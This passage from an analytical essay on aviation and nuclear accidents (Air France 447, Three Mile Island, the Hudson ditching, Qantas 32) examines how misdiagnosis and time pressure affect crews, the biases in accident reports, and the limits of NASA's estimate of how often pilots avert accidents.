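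The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting 46 seconds after the disconnection. Lowering the nose early in that period would still have worked. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up, and neither co-pilot mentioned the warning.

About a minute after the disconnection, all three airspeed displays agreed again, ending what the BEA's findings called a "temporary inconsistency" (quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). The crew now faced a stall and apparently did not know it. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have feared going too fast, because the shaking and the noise of the air could both suggest high speed. The flight director had also reappeared and was indicating that he should raise the nose. He may have shared the common belief that this aircraft could not stall. Pilots practise stalls early in training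 and may meet the approach to one only a few times in a career, so he had little recent experience to weigh against these cues.

The captain returned about 97 seconds after the disconnection. The aircraft was still near 35,000 feet but falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning had just stopped because the airspeed readings had become invalid. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. The captain had not seen what led up to this and would have needed to question the co-pilots to find out. They told him that they had lost control and had tried everything.

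According to the BEA, after roughly two minutes "only an extremely purposeful crew with a good comprehension of the situation" could perhaps have regained control. The crew therefore needed to act long before the aircraft reached the sea.

Each cause quickly led to the next, whereas in SPAR-H the causes are separate multipliers. Surprise led to the abrupt climb, which slowed the aircraft. The confusing messages distracted the second pilot from watching the climb, and the wrong diagnosis then made the stall warning look like one more fault. An analyst who rated each condition before the flight would have missed these interactions.

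### Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had far more time. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened and then failed to close. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of cooling water, more than a third of its total.

Throughout that time the crew could have stopped the accident simply by closing a backup valve or leaving the emergency pumps alone. The pumps had started automatically and were delivering 1,000 gallons a minute, while the losses averaged about 320. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. In its *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that without this cut there would have been no core damage, even with the valve stuck open.

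Two readings misled the operators. A panel light showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and they assumed the valve had shut. The pressuriser also appeared to be filling. When it leaks at the top, steam forming elsewhere in the system can push water up into it, so its level can rise while the reactor is losing water. Their training had taught them to keep that level within limits and avoid filling the pressuriser completely, so they cut the flow.

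Stress doesn't explain this well. The commission found that the plant's managers and engineers also had difficulty analysing what was happening. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an operator from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that later lost its feedwater, recalls that his crew also turned off the emergency pumps in a similar event 18 months before Three Mile Island. He says both crews did what they had been told to do. He has an obvious interest in defending operators, but two crews making the same choice at different plants suggests a shared misunderstanding rather than panic in one crew.

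On Air France 447, recovery became physically impossible within about two minutes. At Three Mile Island, the backup valve and the pumps remained available for hours, but the operators had almost no control because they were solving the wrong problem. Extra time does not give a crew more control if they spend it acting on a mistaken diagnosis. It can even make things worse, as it did at Three Mile Island, where the reactor lost more water every minute the pumps were turned down.

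Crews can recover from a wrong diagnosis, as did all the simulator crews who missed their first deadline for feed-and-bleed cooling. The operators at Three Mile Island eventually closed the backup valve, but too late to prevent severe damage to the core. More time helps if the crew gets evidence that contradicts its first diagnosis. A designer who gives operators another hour should therefore also give them a way to check that diagnosis, such as an indicator of the valve's actual position.

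### Rescues over New York and Singapore

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) puts the loss of thrust at about 3.27 p.m., and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-214 N106US, Thursday 15 January 2009* lists the accident at 3.31. The crew therefore had about four minutes, much the same as the crew of Air France 447. They landed the A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

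The most important difference was probably how easy the failure was to understand. An aircraft that has lost both engines will soon come down, and within seconds the pilots could start choosing where to land. They also divided the work, with the captain flying while the first officer tried to restart the engines. On Air France 447, both pilots spent much of the first minute trying to identify the fault, and neither had the climb under control.

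The skills needed were also closer to everyday ones. Ditching an airliner is rare, but airline pilots control speed and descent by hand near the ground as part of an ordinary landing. They hand-fly far less often at 35,000 feet.

The crew's options still shrank fast. The pilots first turned back towards LaGuardia, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. In the investigation's simulator tests, some pilots who turned back the moment the engines failed reached a runway. The aircraft crashed in the one run that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do. This was only a single run, but it suggests that half a minute of ordinary human delay was enough to put the airport out of reach. The crew could still reach the river, and the NTSB concluded that landing there offered the best chance of a survivable accident.

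Rosenkrans (2010), in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*, notes that the NTSB agreed with the public that "fortuitous" circumstances contributed to everyone's survival. The NTSB also credited nearby rescuers and the cabin crew's handling of the evacuation. The same flying over open sea at night could have ended with many deaths, so the pilots had less control over the outcome than everyone's survival suggests.

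The crew of Qantas flight 32 faced a much more complicated failure but had much more time. In November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged systems throughout the aircraft. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, including two who were there to conduct or supervise a check of the captain. They spent about 50 minutes working through the fault messages, then landed at Singapore with nobody hurt. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a US working group of regulators, airlines, pilots and manufacturers, lists the flight among the rare cases in which checklists were missing or several applied at once, and pilots had to rely on their own knowledge and experience.

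The Qantas crew had far more messages to read than the Air France crew, but their aircraft stayed flyable while they read them. Their extra pilots had also been present from the start. The captain of Air France 447 was also an experienced extra pilot, but he arrived without knowing what had happened in the previous 97 seconds. An additional person seems to help most if they have followed events from the beginning, or if there is time to brief them.

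### Why accident reports can't give a rate

Accident reports can't show how fast control shrinks, for instance how much of it a crew loses with each minute of delay, because they mostly leave out the crews who coped.

Suppose 1,000 crews meet the same fault, 300 of them misread it, and 10 of those 300 crash. Misreading the fault leads to a crash one time in 30, but it looks fatal to anyone who reads only the accident reports, because every report describes a crew that misread the fault.

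The BEA studied other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and survived. None of them carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. These reactions were therefore ordinary, and they can't by themselves explain the crash of Air France 447. The most important question is why the pilot kept pulling the nose up, and the BEA could offer only possible answers.

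In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues compare the problem to one the statistician Abraham Wald faced in the Second World War. Analysts had mapped the bullet holes in bombers that returned and wanted to put armour where the holes were. Wald realised that the armour should go where there were none, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, because they study the aircraft that were lost and rarely the ones that returned.

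A crew's departure from the published arrival route is weak evidence of what caused a crash, because most flights that land safely also stray from it. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully kept to the published heights and tracks.

Hindsight adds a second distortion. An investigator knows from the first day that the Air France aircraft was stalled, so 54 seconds of stall warning look impossible to miss. The pilots heard the warning amid other alarms, without knowing that the aircraft was stalled. The captain's decision to rest just before the aircraft entered a stormy region also looks careless in retrospect. The BEA points out that most of the airline's captains chose to rest during the same period, and that thousands of flights cross that region every year without incident.

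Hindsight can similarly lead people to judge successful crews more generously. If the rescue boats had been further from flight 1549 and passengers had died in the water, people might have spent years asking why the captain had not tried to reach LaGuardia, even though his decision would have been just as good.

Even a perfect report on one accident can't show how likely crews are to run out of time, because it covers only one crew that did. The tube-rupture studies could estimate that chance because researchers timed many crews handling the same event. Accident reports are better evidence of how one cause can lead to another, which a simulator study of time pressure alone would miss.

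### How often crews step in successfully

A count of successful interventions would fill part of the gap. The most widely quoted figures come from the 2013 working group, which obtained data from trained observers in the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights around the world. The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of these flights and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it.

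The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also found malfunctions in over half of the 20 major incidents it reviewed, but in only 15 per cent of the 26 accidents, or about four. It describes the incidents as cases in which pilots successfully managed the risk. This comparison doesn't establish that crews usually rescue flights with malfunctions, because the number of accidents with malfunctions is so small and the group selected both sets for involving control of the flight path. The group also warns that differences between its sources make a simple comparison inappropriate.

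NASA researchers later used the 20 per cent figure to compare how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, started from 244 million airliner departures and 388 accidents between 2007 and 2016. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of the accidents, and pilots managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights that ended safely, there were about 310 accidents involving human error and 48.8 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction. That is roughly 157,000 successful interventions for every accident involving human error.

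Holbrook called this calculation a thought experiment. It is a good reminder that safety data ignore nearly everything pilots do, but it has a serious flaw as an estimate of how often pilots prevent accidents, because it assumes that the crew made a large difference every time. The observers recorded malfunctions as threats without judging what would have happened if the crew had done nothing, so a broken instrument with a working spare beside it could count the same as a failing engine.

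The table shows how much depends on this assumption. The shares in the first column are invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the crew | Accidents averted | Accidents averted for each one involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |

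The other assumptions matter much less. According to Holbrook's source, 70 to 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, and using 70 raises the ratio only to about 180,000. Applying a rate from 9,155 observed flights to every airliner in the world is more doubtful, but even if the true rate were half as high, the ratio would still be nearly 80,000. The comparison is also lopsided because it counts every malfunction that ended well but only the errors that ended in an accident, leaving out the many that pilots or their colleagues correct.

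The claim has grown stronger as people have repeated it. The working group wrote that malfunctions were a threat on 20 per cent of flights. Holbrook and colleagues wrote of malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), which a NASA team wrote for the magazine of the American pilots' union ALPA, still calls the calculation a thought exercise, but says that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" 157,000 times for each error that contributed to an accident. The British pilots' union BALPA presents the figure as a NASA study's estimate and adds that the real rate is probably far higher, because the figure covers only malfunctions. Pilots' unions have a stake in the claim, and the ALPA article also argues against reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit.

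BALPA is right that pilots deal with much more than malfunctions, but not every safe flight is evidence of control. Airlines generally want crews to abandon an unstabilised approach, one in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled for landing. In the observers' data, crews abandoned only 3 per cent of them. The other 97 per cent ended in safe landings, though about a tenth of all the unstabilised approaches exceeded some limit on the way. The safe landings don't show whether those crews judged the risk well or relied on a margin that would not have been there on a wet runway.

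A better count would grade interventions by how much they mattered. SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk to test pilots, proposes a scale for identifying and categorising them. Holbrook and colleagues instead used recorded data from 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast as they descended through 1,000 feet. An algorithm learned which patterns tended to come before the excess speed. The researchers then looked for flights that showed the same patterns but ended normally, and found examples in which the pilot had reset the speed or slowed the descent in time.

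This method comes closer to measuring control because it compares flights that were likely to develop the same problem. But excess speed at 1,000 feet is far less serious than an accident, and the recordings don't show what the pilot was thinking. The method would also be hard to apply to events as rare as a double engine failure, since there would be too few flights to learn from.

Researchers can use simulators to study rare failures. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* describes a test that NASA and the FAA ran in a Boeing 737-800 simulator because there was little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert. In a simulator, many crews can face the same failure with the same amount of time, and researchers can record the successes as well as the crashes. To estimate from the results how many accidents crews avert, researchers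 would still need to know how often each failure happens on real flights and what would have happened to the aircraft if nobody had intervened.
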